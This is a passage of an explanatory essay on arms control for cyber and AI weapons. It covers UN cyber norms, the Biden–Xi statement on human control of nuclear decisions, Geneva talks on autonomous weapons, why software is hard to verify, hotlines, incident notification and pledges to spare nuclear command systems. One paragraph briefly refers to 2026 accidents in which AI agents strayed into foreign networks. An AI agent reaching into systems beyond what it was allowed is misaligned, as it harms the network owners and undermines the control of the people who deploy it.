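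### What states have promised

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. One norm is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine the same day. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

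The attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2016 and 2022 also appear to have breached the norm. The disruption of American water and energy controllers in 2026 would appear to be another breach if the US agencies are right to blame Iran. Each accused government can deny responsibility or argue that the law of war permitted the attack. The norm is not legally binding and has no inspectors or automatic penalty. It may have prevented some attacks without anyone knowing, but there is little public evidence of restraint. It has been most clearly useful to victims, who can cite it as an agreed standard when they accuse someone.

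In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement appeared in accounts of their meeting rather than in a treaty. It did not define "control", so a president who approved the only option an AI system presented would arguably satisfy it. It also did not cover the warning systems and advice that shape the decision. Neither government had announced plans to hand the decision to a machine, so the statement is not known to have changed either government's behaviour.

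Rules on autonomous weapons have developed more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum decides by consensus, so a single country can weaken or block a text. Because the forum deals with conventional weapons, even a strict treaty might not cover autonomous cyber attacks.

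### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Long-range missiles are large, take years to build and need storage sites. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required identifying numbers on missiles, and both sides could monitor bases by satellite. Verification made large-scale cheating hard to hide, but it did not guarantee that the treaty would last. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

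Cheating on missile limits matters only on a large scale, because a few extra missiles barely change the balance. If each hidden missile had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, a state that hid 100 would have a 99.4 per cent chance of getting caught. But a single hidden copy of an attack program could do serious harm, and with the same 5 per cent chance of discovery, it would go undetected 95 per cent of the time. The state could also delete the copy before inspectors arrived and restore it after they left.

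Cyber weapons are also harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector can count a missile without disabling it, but one who examined a cyber weapon could have the flaw it exploits fixed in their own country's systems, so the owner has a strong reason to refuse. Even an honest inspection might not establish what the software is for, because spying and sabotage need much of the same code, and the same AI model can find flaws for a bank or an army.

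Inspectors could verify only some limits on drones. They could count airframes, at least large ones, but they could not tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval before it strikes, and a software update after the inspection could remove that step. Enforcing rules about how a weapon behaves may have to rely on records of its use, which the owner can withhold or alter.

### What governments could do without verification

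States can use a hotline without proving to each other what weapons they have. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents, and in 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Outsiders can't tell whether the warning prevented anything.

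A denial over a hotline is weak evidence, because guilty and innocent governments would both deny an attack. It is more convincing when it comes with useful evidence. For example, officers might think there is a 30 per cent chance that an intruder in a warning system is preparing an attack. Their rival then sends details that let them remove the intruder. If an innocent government would send such details 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent, the officers should lower their estimate to about 5 per cent. A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

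Incident notification agreements require such messages. A 1971 agreement already requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Extending that duty to cases where an AI agent strays into a foreign network would suit the accidents of 2026 well, because the country responsible would often have records of what its agent had done, though it would need to hear from the developer quickly. Some governments would keep quiet to avoid admitting that an intruder had got into their networks.

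States could go further and promise not to interfere with one another's nuclear command systems (NC3). A partial precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site since, even when they fought in 2025. Each had other good reasons for restraint, so the agreement may explain only part of it.

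NC3 would be harder to put on a list. Naming every protected satellite and radio link would show an enemy what to attack if the promise failed, but a vague list would make accidental attacks more likely. Entanglement is another problem, because a state would be reluctant to spare a satellite that was also directing the tanks attacking its army. In Schneider and colleagues' war game, more than four fifths of the teams that had a way into the enemy's NC3 used it after an invasion.

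A promise not to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would probably have most effect before a crisis. Hackers need time to get into these systems, so a government that kept its hackers out in peacetime would have fewer options for such an attack when a crisis began. Its rival could not confirm that it had done so. But military planners would at least have an order from their own leaders not to prepare the attack, and an intruder discovered in NC3 would be harder to excuse as routine espionage. That could also be dangerous, because a victim that no longer believed in routine espionage might respond to a spy as if the spy were preparing a first strike.
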